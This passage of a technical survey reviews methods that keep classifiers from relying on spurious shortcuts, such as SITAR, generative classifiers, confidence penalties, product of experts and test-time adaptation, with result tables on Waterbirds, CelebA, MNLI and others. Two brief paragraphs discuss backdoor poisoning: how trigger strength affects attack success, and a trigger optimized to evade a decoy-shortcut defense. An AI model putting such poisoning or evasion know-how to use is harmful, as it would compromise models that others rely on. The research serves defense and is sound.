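where L_ori is the loss on the complete features and L_spu is the loss on the suspected shortcut alone. The new layer should therefore classify the examples correctly while making poor predictions from the shortcut. The risk is that different classes can also share legitimate features. A landbird mistaken for a waterbird might really look like one.

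The search needs held-out examples because a network makes too few mistakes on its training data. Zheng and colleagues used half of each validation set and tuned by worst-class accuracy, which requires no group labels. The table gives average and worst-group accuracy. In this comparison, last-layer retraining used class labels instead of group labels.

| | Waterbirds | CelebA | MNLI | CivilComments |
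|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 93.3% / 80.3% | 95.2% / 45.6% | 82.2% / 67.0% | 92.2% / 58.5% |
| Last-layer retraining | 95.0% / 90.3% | 92.9% / 72.2% | 81.8% / 72.6% | 85.8% / 76.6% |
| ShortcutProbe | 95.0% / 90.8% | 91.4% / 83.4% | 82.6% / 74.3% | 88.5% / 79.9% |

The Waterbirds result is weak evidence that searching for shortcuts helps. The validation set is balanced between backgrounds, so the correlation was already absent from the data used for retraining, and ordinary last-layer retraining did almost as well. CelebA is better evidence, with a gain of 11 points over last-layer retraining. But in a test on chest X-rays, the method still helped somewhat when random directions replaced the ones it had found, so some of the benefit may not come from identifying a shortcut.

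SITAR, the method in *Shortcut Invariance* (Pal, Varshney and Rai, 2025), can work without exceptions to the shortcut in the training data, but it relies on a stronger assumption. It trains three networks together. One compresses each image into a short list of numbers, another reconstructs the image from the list, and the third, the classifier, predicts the label from the list. Ideally, each number describes one property, such as color. SITAR assumes that the numbers describing the shortcut correlate more strongly with the label than those describing the core feature.

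During training, SITAR adds random noise to each number in proportion to v, the number's correlation with the label. The classifier has to predict the correct label from the noisy list and give similar outputs with and without the noise. Pal and colleagues show that, for small amounts of noise, this training mainly penalizes the classifier's sensitivity to each number in proportion to v². A number with a correlation of 0.9 therefore gets nine times the penalty of one with a correlation of 0.3.

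On colored digits, one number had a correlation of about 0.72 with the label, and changing it altered the color while mostly preserving the shape. When color matched the label in every training image, SITAR scored 70.3% on test images that mostly reversed the link, while standard training, Learning from Failure and Just Train Twice all scored 0%. When color was uninformative in training, SITAR was about six points less accurate than standard training (68.8% versus 74.4%).

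These digits suit the assumption unusually well, because the deliberately wrong labels make shape a less reliable guide than color. If a single core property were the clearest sign of the correct class, SITAR would add the most noise to that property and make the classifier less likely to use it.

SITAR was much less successful on Waterbirds when the training data contained no exceptions. Its worst-group accuracy was 31.0%, compared with 23.9% for standard training. Pal and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of separating the bird from a complex background, and point to a worst-group accuracy of 87.3% when they started from a pretrained network's features. But they also put the exceptions back into the training data for that experiment, so it does not show that better features alone would solve the problem.

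### Generative classifiers

An ordinary classifier learns the probability of each label y given an input x, written p(y | x). A generative classifier learns p(x | y), the probability of the input given the label, and then uses Bayes' rule:

p(y | x) = p(x | y) p(y) / p(x)

Since p(x) is the same for every label, the classifier chooses the label with the largest p(x | y) p(y). In effect, it compares how well a photograph fits its models of waterbird and landbird photographs.

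An ordinary classifier can reach a low loss on the 980 majority photographs by using the background, and those photographs then have little influence on training. A generative classifier's loss is −ln p(x | y), which depends on every part of the photograph. Learning that waterbirds usually appear on water helps it predict the background but leaves most of the bird's appearance unexplained, so it can still lower its loss by learning what waterbirds look like. It can learn this from the 980 majority photographs as well as the 20 exceptions.

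Li and colleagues measured gradients on CivilComments in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*. In the ordinary classifier, the gradient from majority examples soon almost vanished. In the generative classifier, majority and minority examples had similar gradients, which grew slightly during training.

A classifier that learns both features may still follow the wrong one. Suppose the classes are equally common and a generative classifier treats bird and background as independent given the label. For a landbird on water, the background is 49 times as likely under "waterbird" as under "landbird" (0.98 to 0.02). If the bird's appearance is 1,000 times as likely under "landbird", the classifier chooses "landbird" by about 20 to 1, but if it is only 19 times as likely, the classifier chooses "waterbird", as the combined classifier did in the original example.

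For images, Li and colleagues used diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from a picture. They added noise to each test image, had the model predict the noise once for each label, and chose the label with the smallest average error. For text, they put a marker for the label before each comment and trained a language model to predict the words that followed. They then chose the label that made the whole comment most probable.

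Without using group labels for training or tuning, they compared these classifiers with ordinary ones on five datasets, including FMoW, a collection of satellite images. The first number in each cell is accuracy on data like the training data. The second is worst-group accuracy, which for FMoW means accuracy in the worst region during a different period. For Camelyon17, the second number is accuracy at a new hospital.

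| | Standard training | Learning from Failure | Just Train Twice | Balancing the classes | Generative classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8% / 32.2% | 86.4% / 28.9% | 88.1% / 32.9% | 90.8% / 31.6% | 96.8% / 79.4% |
| CelebA | 92.4% / 50.5% | 90.8% / 34.0% | 91.9% / 42.1% | 94.1% / 68.9% | 91.2% / 69.4% |
| Camelyon17 | 95.2% / 78.3% | 90.5% / 66.3% | 88.1% / 65.8% | 95.2% / 78.3% | 98.3% / 90.8% |
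| FMoW | 51.1% / 27.5% | 49.6% / 31.0% | 52.1% / 31.8% | 39.3% / 26.1% | 62.8% / 35.8% |
| CivilComments | 90.6% / 53.3% | 87.9% / 49.4% | 89.2% / 55.6% | 90.1% / 58.1% | 79.8% / 61.4% |

Just Train Twice scored 32.9% on the worst group of Waterbirds in Li and colleagues' trial, compared with 86.7% in its original trial. The original trial used group labels for tuning and a network pretrained on ImageNet, while Li and colleagues trained all the classifiers from scratch. Their image models still used a pretrained component to compress the pictures. Replacing it with a simple compression method fitted to each dataset lowered the generative classifier's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 79.4% to 61.7%, still almost twice the score of standard training. On Camelyon17, the same change raised accuracy at the new hospital from 90.8% to 93.8%.

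The generative classifier did best in the worst group on all five datasets, but its advantage on two of them is doubtful. On CelebA, balancing the classes did almost as well in the worst group and better on average. On CivilComments, the generative classifier gained 8.1 points in the worst group over standard training but lost 10.8 points on average, while balancing the classes gained 4.8 points in the worst group and lost only half a point on average.

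Li and colleagues also tested whether the training objective caused the difference on CivilComments. The same kind of language model had a worst-group accuracy of 35.7% when trained to predict the label from the comment, 35.4% when it also had to predict the comment without knowing the label, and 61.4% when trained to predict the comment from the label. Learning to model text was therefore not enough to improve worst-group accuracy. On images, larger ordinary networks did not close the gap, so size does not explain those results.

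In a simpler test with linear models, the generative model's advantage depended on how noisy the core feature was. The shortcut matched the label 90% of the time, and the core feature averaged +1 in one class and −1 in the other. When the core feature's standard deviation was 0.15, the generative model put almost no weight on the shortcut after as few as 16 training examples, while logistic regression needed thousands. When the standard deviation was 0.6, the generative model did worse than logistic regression on both ordinary and shifted data.

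The limit on what can be learned from labels also applies to generative classifiers. If every waterbird in the training data is on water, the model learns both the water and the bird as features of waterbird photographs. Its label for a landbird on water would then depend on whether the bird or the background distinguishes the classes more strongly in the model, and the background covers far more of the picture.

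Generative classifiers are also slow. With two classes and 100 samples of noise for each, the diffusion model has to process every image 200 times, whereas an ordinary classifier processes it once. Li and colleagues consider this too slow for practical use.

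## Objectives that raise entropy or limit confidence

Generative classifiers avoid shortcuts by changing what a model has to predict, which makes them slow. A cheaper approach keeps the ordinary classifier and changes how much confidence it gains, or how much it learns, from a shortcut. Many methods of this kind use entropy, a measure of how spread out a probability distribution p is:

H(p) = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

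A prediction of 50% for each of two classes has an entropy of 0.693 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). A prediction of 95% and 5% has an entropy of 0.199 nats, and a certain prediction has zero entropy.

Methods called "entropy-based" have little in common. They change the entropy of different distributions, and some raise it while others lower it.

| Method | Whose entropy changes | Direction |
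|---|---|---|
| Confidence penalty | The classifier's predictions on all training examples | Up |
| Learned-Mixin+H | The contribution of a bias-only model | Down |
| Confidence regularization | The training targets of examples that the shortcut explains | Up |
| Attention entropy regularization | The attention that each word pays to the others | Up |
| Entropic augmentation | The classifier's predictions on edited images | Up |
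| Test-time adaptation | The classifier's predictions on unlabeled test images | Down |

### Penalizing confidence on every example

Pereyra and colleagues proposed the general confidence penalty in 2017. It subtracts a multiple of the entropy from the usual loss:

−ln p_y − βH(p)

Here p_y is the probability of the correct label. With two classes and β = 0.5, the loss on an example is lowest when p_y is about 0.90, and greater certainty raises it.

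Spectral decoupling, the method that Pezeshki and colleagues proposed in *Gradient Starvation*, penalizes the size of the score ŷ instead:

ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ) + (λ/2)ŷ²

With λ = 0.1, this loss is lowest at a margin m of about 1.6, which corresponds to a probability of 0.84. Puli and colleagues count spectral decoupling as one of four margin-control losses. Another, σ-stitch, equals the logistic loss up to a threshold u and then increases, so that a margin m above u has the same loss as a margin of 2u − m. If u is 2, a margin of 3 has the same loss as a margin of 1.

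None of these penalties uses information about which feature is the shortcut, but they can still remove a shortcut, as in the example of the thousand bird photographs. Suppose a model has one weight for the bird and one for the background, and the bird feature always predicts the label correctly. The margin is the sum of the two weights on the 980 majority photographs, and the bird weight minus the background weight on the 20 exceptions. With spectral decoupling and λ = 0.1, the loss is lowest when every margin is 1.6, which requires a bird weight of 1.6 and a background weight of zero.

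The result changes if the model misreads 5% of the birds in every group, because no pair of weights then gives every photograph the same margin. The best weights are about 0.5 for the bird and 1.1 for the background, so the classifier still follows the background whenever the two cues disagree, with 66% confidence instead of 72% without the penalty. More generally, given unlimited data and a flexible enough model, a penalty that treats the classes alike lowers confidence without changing the best guess for any input. The penalty can help only when several solutions fit the limited training data and standard training would end at one that uses the shortcut.

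The penalty also needs exceptions to the correlation in the training data. If every background matched its bird, any two weights that add up to 1.6 would have the same loss. In *Look Beyond Bias with Entropic Adversarial Data Augmentation*, Duboudin, Dellandréa and colleagues (2023) tested spectral decoupling on CIFAR-10 photographs with a small corner patch whose color always identified the class. When all the test images had the same patch, accuracy was 10.4%, compared with 10.3% for standard training and 10% for guessing.

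On CelebA, which does have exceptions to the spurious correlation, spectral decoupling raised worst-group accuracy from 40.4% to 83.2% and lowered average accuracy from 94.6% to 91.6%. These results are close to those of group DRO, and the loss used no gender labels. However, Pezeshki and colleagues used a variant that pulls scores toward a chosen value rather than zero, with separate settings for blond and dark hair, so they had four numbers to tune. On unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs, the penalty did not reduce accuracy, which was 92.9% compared with 92.8% for standard training.

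Their result on colored digits is harder to interpret. With the confidence penalty, accuracy on test images that reversed the link between color and label rose from 23.7% to 68.4%, even though color was the more reliable cue in training and the penalty should not have changed the best prediction. They chose the settings by accuracy on those same test images, which may account for much of the gain. On blank images with only the misleading color, the networks trained with and without the penalty were both right 9.4% of the time, but the average entropy of their predictions was 0.41 with the penalty and 0.00 without it. Color still led the penalized network to predict the wrong class, but weakly enough for the shape of a digit to outweigh it.

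Puli and colleagues ran a broader comparison on three datasets. The first number in each cell is worst-group accuracy when they tuned each method with group labels. The second is worst-group accuracy when they tuned without group labels, using accuracy averaged equally over the classes.

| | CelebA | Waterbirds | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 72.8% / 57.5% | 70.8% / 69.1% | 60.1% / 60.7% |
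| Just Train Twice | 75.2% / 53.3% | 71.7% / 71.7% | 69.9% / 53.4% |
| Spectral decoupling | 81.4% / 70.3% | 80.5% / 78.7% | 69.9% / 67.8% |
| σ-stitch | 81.1% / 76.7% | 75.9% / 74.5% | 67.8% / 66.0% |

Without group labels, Just Train Twice loses most of its benefit on two of the datasets, while the margin-control losses keep most of theirs. Training with these losses also takes no longer than standard training. But each figure averages only two runs, and the losses had separate settings for each class, so part of the gain may come from balancing the classes. The comparison reports only worst-group accuracy, so any loss in average accuracy is unknown.

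Ordinary training settings can limit margins by accident. On CelebA, the worst-group accuracy of standard training varied by more than 20 points with the learning rate and the weight penalty. The best run used large values of both, and its loss stayed at about 0.4 in the majority and minority groups. Puli and colleagues suggest that such settings make training too unstable for margins to keep growing.

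Confidence also matters for planted triggers. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) analyzes regularized linear classifiers and finds that a backdoor attack works best at a moderate trigger strength. A very strong trigger pushes the loss on poisoned examples into its flat tail, where they have little influence on the weights. Experiments with a ResNet-18 showed the same pattern. The study proposes no defense. A confidence penalty removes the flat tail, so it might help a network learn a strong trigger, but this remains untested.

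### Assigning the shortcut to a bias-only model

Developers who know the shortcut can train a bias-only model, one deliberately limited to using it, and then train the main model on whatever the bias-only model leaves unexplained. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, tested several ways of combining the two. The simplest is a product of experts, which multiplies the main model's probability p for each class by the bias-only model's probability b and rescales the results to add up to 1:

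p̂ ∝ p × b

Training minimizes the loss of the combined prediction p̂ but updates only the main model. After training, developers use the main model without the bias-only model.

In the bird example, a bias-only model that sees the background would give the matching label a probability of 0.98. If the main model starts at 50% for each class, the combined prediction already gives the correct label a probability of 0.98 on the majority photographs and 0.02 on the exceptions. The main model therefore starts at the point that the network in the gradient starvation example reached after learning the background. The gradients on the background weight from the two groups of photographs cancel, so training doesn't push the main model to use the background.

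However, the gradient on the bird weight is as weak as in that example, less than a tenth of what it would be without the bias-only model. The product of experts therefore keeps the main model from learning the shortcut, but the main model still gets a weak learning signal. Clark and colleagues observe the same problem, which in effect shrinks the training set.

The product also assumes that the shortcut and the remaining evidence are independent once the label is known. To break this assumption, Clark and colleagues added one token to the start of each MNLI hypothesis and another to the end. In 80% of pairs, the first token indicated the right label nine times out of ten, and the final token was "0". In the rest, the first token was random and the final token was "1". The bias-only model received only the first token. When the final token was "1", the main model learned to cancel out the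 bias-only model's useless prediction. It gave a probability of 22.5% to the class that the first token indicated, whereas a model that ignored the token would have given that class 33%.

Learned-Mixin fixes this by letting the main model adjust the weight of the bias-only model for each input x:

p̂ ∝ p × b^g(x)

In the same experiment, g was about 1.9 when the token was informative and zero when it was random. Accuracy with randomized tokens was 63.2% for standard training, 71.9% for the product of experts and 75.8% for Learned-Mixin. The Learned-Mixin result is close to the 78.9% reached by a model trained on random tokens.

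But because the weight g is flexible, the main model can still learn the shortcut and set g to zero. Learned-Mixin+H discourages this by adding a penalty to the loss, w times the entropy of b^g(x) after rescaling. Suppose the bias-only model gives three classes probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The entropy of its term is 1.10 when g = 0, 0.64 when g = 1 and 0.16 when g = 2. The penalty therefore favors a large g, which makes the bias-only model contribute to the combined prediction. The penalty makes the bias term more confident but does not directly limit the main model's confidence.

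The table gives accuracy on data where the shortcut fails, then on ordinary test data if Clark and colleagues report it. Reweighting, a simpler method, gives less weight to examples the bias-only model gets right.

| | VQA-CP | SQuAD with distractors | TriviaQA, new kind of question | HANS, with BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 39.2 | 42.5 / 80.6 | 41.2 / 59.3 | 62.4 / 84.2 |
| Reweighting | 40.1 | 41.6 / 80.6 | 40.1 / 59.2 | 69.2 / 83.5 |
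| Product of experts | 39.9 | 47.2 / 78.6 | 44.4 / 60.0 | 67.9 / 83.0 |
| Learned-Mixin | 48.7 | 42.3 / 80.4 | 41.2 / 61.6 | 64.0 / 84.3 |
| Learned-Mixin+H | 52.1 | 51.8 / 75.9 | 47.8 / 57.7 | 66.2 / 84.0 |

VQA-CP is a dataset of questions about pictures in which the usual answers differ between training and testing. For example, the most common answer to "What sport" questions is "tennis" in training and "skiing" in the test. In the SQuAD test, each passage contains an extra sentence that resembles the question but gives a wrong answer. The TriviaQA models were trained without any questions about places.

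On SQuAD, the weight g given to the bias-only model averaged 0.13 without the entropy penalty, so that model had little effect. With the penalty, g averaged 5.16, and the score rose by almost ten points on passages with distractors but fell by more than four on ordinary ones. The gains are probably overestimated, because Clark and colleagues had no suitable validation data and chose the strength of the penalty using the test set. On HANS, a challenge set that tests reliance on word overlap, BERT did better with plain reweighting than with any of the ensembles.

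A recent backdoor defense divides the work in a similar way. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) adds a shortcut branch to the network, on the assumption that this branch will learn poisoned examples early in training. In one test against the BadNets attack, the defense reduced attack success from 100% to zero and raised clean accuracy from 73.1% to 75.5%. The paper also tests a trigger optimized to keep poisoned examples out of the shortcut branch. This worked in the network used to design the trigger, where the attack succeeded 99.8% of the time in the main branch and 55.6% in the shortcut branch. When a new network was trained with the defense, the shortcut branch still learned the poisoned examples at first.

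### Softer targets for examples the shortcut explains

The product of experts loses accuracy because the main model learns little from examples that the shortcut explains. Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Mind the Trade-off*, proposed keeping these examples but teaching the model to be less certain about them. Their method, confidence regularization, first trains an ordinary classifier, called the teacher, and a bias-only model. It then softens the teacher's prediction t for each training example:

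sⱼ = tⱼ^(1−β) / Σₖ tₖ^(1−β)

β is the probability that the bias-only model assigns to the correct label. A new model with the same design as the teacher learns to reproduce the softened predictions.

Suppose the teacher gives "entailment" a probability of 0.90, "neutral" 0.06 and "contradiction" 0.04. If word overlap leads the bias-only model to give the right label a probability of 0.80, the new targets are 0.47, 0.28 and 0.25. If that probability is 0.10 instead, they are 0.87, 0.08 and 0.05. The labels keep the same order in both cases, so even an example with obvious word overlap trains the model toward the teacher's answer.

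For BERT trained on MNLI, confidence regularization raised accuracy on HANS from 61.1% to 69.1% and left ordinary MNLI accuracy at 84.3%. The product of experts reached 69.2% on HANS but lowered ordinary accuracy by 1.6 points. When Utama and colleagues added the bias-only model back to the product after training, ordinary accuracy recovered but the gain on HANS disappeared.

Only part of the improvement came from targeting the shortcut. A model trained on the teacher's unaltered predictions scored 64.4% on HANS, 3.3 points above standard training, although its training did not target word overlap. The targeted softening added another 4.7 points and reduced the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy on MNLI from 9.0 to 5.4 points.

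The method did less well on a dataset where the shortcut predicts the correct label for most examples. In QQP, the task is to decide whether two questions from the website Quora are duplicates. PAWS tests the same skill on pairs that share most of their words but usually differ in meaning. In FEVER, the task is to decide whether evidence supports a claim, and its symmetric version removes the clues in the claim's wording.

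| | Standard training | Product of experts | Learned-Mixin | Confidence regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER, ordinary | 85.8% | 83.3% | 83.1% | 86.4% |
| FEVER, symmetric | 64.4% | 65.5% | 64.9% | 66.2% |
| QQP, duplicates | 88.4% | 80.8% | 77.5% | 85.0% |
| QQP, other pairs | 92.5% | 93.5% | 91.9% | 91.5% |
| PAWS, duplicates | 96.9% | 71.0% | 69.7% | 91.0% |
| PAWS, other pairs | 9.8% | 49.9% | 51.7% | 19.8% |

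On PAWS, BERT labeled almost every pair a duplicate. Confidence regularization changed this only slightly, while the ensembles labeled far fewer pairs as duplicates and so missed many real ones. The bias-only model was right with more than 80% confidence on 53% of QQP's training pairs, compared with 12% of MNLI's. Most of QQP's targets were therefore close to 50/50, which left the new model little to learn from. Adding 2,500 PAWS pairs to the training data raised overall PAWS accuracy to 77.1% with confidence regularization and 71.6% without it. Confidence regularization thus preserves accuracy best when the shortcut is strong in only part of the data.

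### Spreading out attention

The entropy of attention is not directly related to the confidence of a prediction. A transformer such as BERT represents each word as a weighted mixture of all the words in the text, with attention weights that add up to 1. If most of the weight for a word like "girl" falls on the word itself, its representation contains little about the context. A hate-speech classifier may then react to the word wherever it occurs.

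Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues (2022), in *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists*, discourage this with the loss

L = L_class − α Σ H_ℓ

where L_class is the usual cross-entropy and H_ℓ is the average entropy of attention in layer ℓ. Nobody has to list the words that might act as shortcuts.

They tested the method on artificial sentences in which each identity term appears equally often in hateful and harmless contexts. For a dataset of misogynistic English tweets, the method raised BERT's AUC within sentences that mention the same term from 71.0% to 80.1%. On ordinary tweets, BERT's F1 score for hateful content, which combines precision and recall, went from 70.2% to 70.8%. An earlier method that reduces the influence of listed terms reached an AUC of 78.1% with a full list but only 68.6% when terms were missing from it.

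The other two datasets give weaker support. In Italian, the AUC on the artificial sentences rose from 47.3% to 48.6%, so both models did slightly worse than guessing. In the third dataset, the F1 score on ordinary tweets rose from 70.1% to 91.9%, but 88% of the tweets are hateful, so labeling every tweet hateful would score about 94%. On the artificial sentences, half of which are harmless, an F1 score averaged over both classes fell from 50.2% to 40.1%. The method may simply have made this classifier label more text hateful.

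Zayed, Mordido and colleagues (2023), in *Should We Attend More or Less?*, question whether wider attention is the right goal. If the nearby words contain no stereotypes but the rest of the sentence does, attending to more of the sentence could expose the model to more bias. They adjusted attention after training by multiplying the scores that determine the attention weights by a constant. A constant below 1 spreads attention out, and one above 1 concentrates it. For BERT and RoBERTa on three datasets of sexist or toxic text, they chose the constant that most improved fairness between genders while reducing the model's AUC by less than 3%. Spreading attention out worked best in four of the six cases, and concentrating it worked best in the other two, both with RoBERTa.

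In the same comparison, the method of Attanasio and colleagues improved fairness in only one of six cases, by 0.3%, and reduced it by as much as 3.3% in another. The adjustable version improved it in all six, by 0.6% to 2.7%. The fairness score is higher when changing gender words has less effect on the rate of positive predictions, so a classifier that ignored the text would get a perfect score. Zayed and colleagues found that completely uniform attention made the models fairer and less accurate. The two studies used different datasets and measures, so how well the original method works remains unclear, but they show that more attention entropy does not always mean less reliance on a shortcut.

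### Editing images until the classifier is unsure

Duboudin and colleagues tackle the case that defeats a general confidence penalty, where the shortcut has no exceptions. Their reasoning is that the core feature is still visible in every image and the classifier merely has no need of it. Their method removes the shortcut from copies of the training images in these steps:

1. A first classifier trains in the standard way and learns the shortcut.
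2. An encoder and a decoder learn to rebuild each image from two parts, the first classifier's features and everything else.
3. The decoder also produces an edited copy of each image. Its loss includes −(1/N) Σ ln qᵢ, where N is the number of classes and q is a final classifier's prediction for the copy. This term is lowest when all classes are equally likely. Other terms penalize changes to the parts of the image that the first classifier did not use.
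4. The final classifier learns the correct labels of both the originals and the edited copies.

Steps 3 and 4 work against each other. The decoder removes whatever makes a copy easy to classify, so the final classifier has to find other features in the copy.

Duboudin and colleagues planted three shortcuts that always matched the label: the color of a handwritten digit, the color of a patch on a CIFAR-10 photograph, and the position of such a patch. They also used BAR, a set of photographs of six activities whose usual backgrounds change in the test set.

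| Accuracy | Digit color | Patch color | Patch position | BAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, shortcut intact | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97.5% |
| Entropic augmentation, shortcut intact | 99.8% | 93.8% | 98.0% | 97.1% |
| Standard, shortcut uninformative | 18.8% | 10.3% | 10.0% | 49.1% |
| Entropic augmentation, shortcut uninformative | 97.3% | 78.9% | 75.6% | 54.4% |
| Standard, trained and tested without the shortcut | 99.4% | 77.4% | 77.4% | – |

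With planted shortcuts, the final classifier did about as well as one trained on unaltered images. The entropy term was essential for the patch shortcuts. In a smaller version of the experiment, removing it lowered accuracy from 69.2% to 16.0% for patch color and from 67.3% to 17.3% for patch position, because the edited copies kept traces of the patch. The other terms were enough for digit color.

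This success is consistent with the limit on what a method can learn from labels alone, because the final classifier learns the shortcut along with the core feature. The test images for the planted shortcuts all had the same averaged color or patch, which favored no class. The test therefore shows that the classifier learned the core feature, but it does not show which feature the classifier would follow if a digit had the color of another class.

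Accuracy fell only slightly except for patch color, where the classifier lost 6.2 points with the shortcut intact. Wrong labels did not harm entropic augmentation. When the researchers randomized 1% of the labels of the colored digits, it scored 99.0% on data from the same source, while Learning from Failure, which gives extra weight to apparent exceptions, fell to 63.9%. There is much less evidence from more natural images. On BAR, entropic augmentation scored five points higher than standard training but about the same as Learning from Failure, which scored 54.3%.

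### Lowering entropy at test time

Test-time adaptation updates a trained classifier on the unlabeled images it receives in use. Tent, a common version, adjusts the network to lower the entropy of its predictions. This works well when the new images are noisy, blurred or otherwise degraded. At the most severe level of ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption to ImageNet photographs, Tent raised a ResNet-50's average accuracy from 18.0% to 43.1%.

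Lowering entropy can strengthen reliance on a shortcut. Suppose a classifier sees a landbird on water and gives "waterbird" a probability of 0.80, for an entropy of 0.50 nats. Raising that probability to 0.95 would lower the entropy to 0.199 nats, and the update moves in that direction because there is no label to correct it. If the confidence came from the water, the network will rely more on water in later images.

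*Entropy is not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* (2024) measured the effect on two datasets with strong shortcuts. The table gives average and worst-group accuracy.

| | Waterbirds | Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 83.2% / 64.9% | 63.4% / 20.1% |
| Tent | 83.0% / 54.1% | 57.1% / 9.8% |
| DeYO | 87.4% / 73.9% | 78.2% / 67.4% |

On Waterbirds, Tent lowered accuracy by almost 11 points in the worst group but only 0.2 on average, so someone who monitored average accuracy would have missed the damage. In the worst group, the quarter of images with the lowest-entropy predictions had the lowest accuracy, and maps of the network's attention showed that it focused more on the background when it was confidently wrong than when it was confidently right. Some newer methods adapt only to images with low-entropy predictions, on the assumption that confident predictions are usually right,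 but that assumption does not hold for this group.

As a remedy, the study proposes DeYO, which adds a second test. It cuts each image into patches, shuffles them and measures how far the probability of the predicted class falls. If "waterbird" drops from 0.95 to 0.55, the prediction probably depended on the bird's shape, which shuffling destroys. If it drops only to 0.93, the prediction probably came from the water's color or texture, which survive it. DeYO still minimizes entropy, but only on images where the original entropy is low and the drop is large.

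DeYO also did better than Tent on ImageNet-C, with an average accuracy of 48.6%, so in these tests the extra check improved both accuracy and resistance to the shortcut. The check relies on the assumption that shape is a core feature and that the shortcut does not depend on shape. But a chest drain also has a distinctive shape, which shuffling an X-ray would break up, so DeYO could treat a prediction based on the drain as trustworthy.

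## Independent comparisons and the cost in accuracy

Debiasing methods usually raise accuracy in the groups where a shortcut fails, but many also lower average accuracy by a few percentage points. Some of that loss may come from flaws in the methods, but on some datasets no method could avoid a loss.

### When dropping a shortcut has to cost accuracy

Suppose a dataset has two equally common classes, a core feature that matches the label 90% of the time, and a shortcut that matches it 95% of the time, with errors that are independent given the label. The two features disagree on 14% of examples. In those cases the shortcut is right about twice as often as the core feature (9.5% of all examples against 4.5%), so the most accurate rule always follows the shortcut. A classifier that uses only the core feature is five points less accurate on data like the training data, and no training method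 can close that gap.

| How often the shortcut matches the label | Rule that follows the shortcut | Rule that uses only the core feature |
|---|---|---|
| 95%, as in training | 95% | 90% |
| 50%, no better than chance | 50% | 90% |
| 5%, almost fully reversed | 5% | 90% |

The better rule depends on where people will use it. If the shortcut's accuracy falls to chance in some places and stays at 95% elsewhere, the core feature is the better choice once more than one in nine examples come from the places where the shortcut fails.

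A classifier that uses a perfectly predictive core feature instead of a shortcut loses no accuracy, because it scores 100% everywhere. Some of Shah and colleagues' networks scored 95% when 100% was possible because they relied on a shortcut. In Colored MNIST, however, color predicts the training labels more reliably than digit shape does, so a classifier that ignores color is less accurate on that data.

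An accuracy of 90% can also mean that the core feature is clear in some examples and missing in others. Suppose 80% of photographs show the bird clearly and the other 20% show too little of it to identify. A classifier that ignores the background has to guess on the unclear photographs and scores 90%. One that uses the background only for those photographs scores 99% if the background is right 95% of the time, and does worse than the first classifier only if the background is right less than half the time. Its worst-group accuracy is still lower, at 80% compared with 90%, because it gets every unclear photograph wrong in the groups where the background is misleading.

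Anyone who claims that a method removes a shortcut with "no loss of accuracy" therefore needs to specify the test data. The claim could refer to average accuracy with the groups in their training proportions, accuracy averaged equally over the groups, or accuracy in a new setting. In the first example, switching to the core feature lowers the first measure by five points and raises the second by 40. Waterbirds results are easy to misread because the test set has balanced backgrounds, so a plain average over its images is not the accuracy a developer would see on data like the training data.

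### Copied scores and the first large benchmark

Researchers who propose a new method often copy their competitors' scores from earlier papers. *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (2026) does this whenever the original papers give a score, and *SAGE* (2026) does it for every competitor except standard training. Rankings based on copied scores are unreliable because experimental conditions can affect accuracy more than the method does. Standard training reached a worst-group accuracy of 32.2% on Waterbirds when Li and colleagues trained networks from scratch, and 85.5% when Idrissi and colleagues tuned pretrained ones with group labels.

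Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared nine methods under the same conditions, including standard training, group DRO and invariant risk minimization. Each network trained on images from several sources and then classified images from a source excluded from its training. They used seven datasets, tried 20 random combinations of settings per method, and repeated the study three times, training 45,900 networks in total. They concluded that carefully implemented standard training matched the state of the art on every dataset.

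Standard training also beat the best published scores on four datasets, by 0.8 to 2.0 points. Part of that margin probably comes from the network, since Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used a ResNet-50, while most earlier work on two of the datasets used the smaller ResNet-18. The study is only partly about shortcuts, because the sources in six of its seven datasets differ mainly in how the images look. The exception is Colored MNIST, where the link between color and label changes from source to source.

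### Choosing a model without group labels

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method is incomplete until its developers say how to choose its settings. With the 90% and 95% features above, choosing settings on held-out data from the training sources would favor a classifier that follows the shortcut, whatever method produced it. Holding out one whole source at a time is better if new sources differ from the training sources in the same way that the training sources differ from one another. Choosing on data from the test source uses information that a developer would not have, so Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't accept it as a valid benchmark.

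Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, measured how much this choice matters. They trained more than 10,000 models, using 20 methods and 12 datasets of images, text and medical data. On six of the datasets, they compared several rules for when to stop training against the stopping point with the highest worst-group accuracy on the test data. Relative to that point, stopping at the highest average accuracy lowered worst-group accuracy by 15.0 points on average, and by 30.9 points on CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays. Stopping at the highest accuracy in the worst class, which requires no group labels, lowered it by only 1.8 points.

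The worst-class rule works well when the worst group belongs to a class on which the classifier does poorly, as blond men do in CelebA. It would fail on the thousand bird photographs because it would select the classifier that uses only the background, which is three points more accurate in both classes.

The table gives worst-group accuracy for some of the methods that Yang and colleagues trained and tuned without group labels. Methods that normally balance or protect groups had to use classes instead.

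| | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MNLI | Average of 12 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 69.1% | 57.6% | 63.2% | 66.4% | 59.9% |
| Learning from Failure | 75.0% | 53.0% | 42.2% | 57.3% | 52.9% |
| Just Train Twice | 71.2% | 48.3% | 51.0% | 65.1% | 60.1% |
| Group DRO, applied to classes | 73.1% | 68.3% | 61.5% | 64.1% | 64.5% |
| Classifier retraining on balanced classes | 76.3% | 69.6% | 67.8% | 65.4% | 66.1% |
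| Deep feature reweighting | 89.0% | 73.7% | 64.4% | 63.8% | 66.2% |

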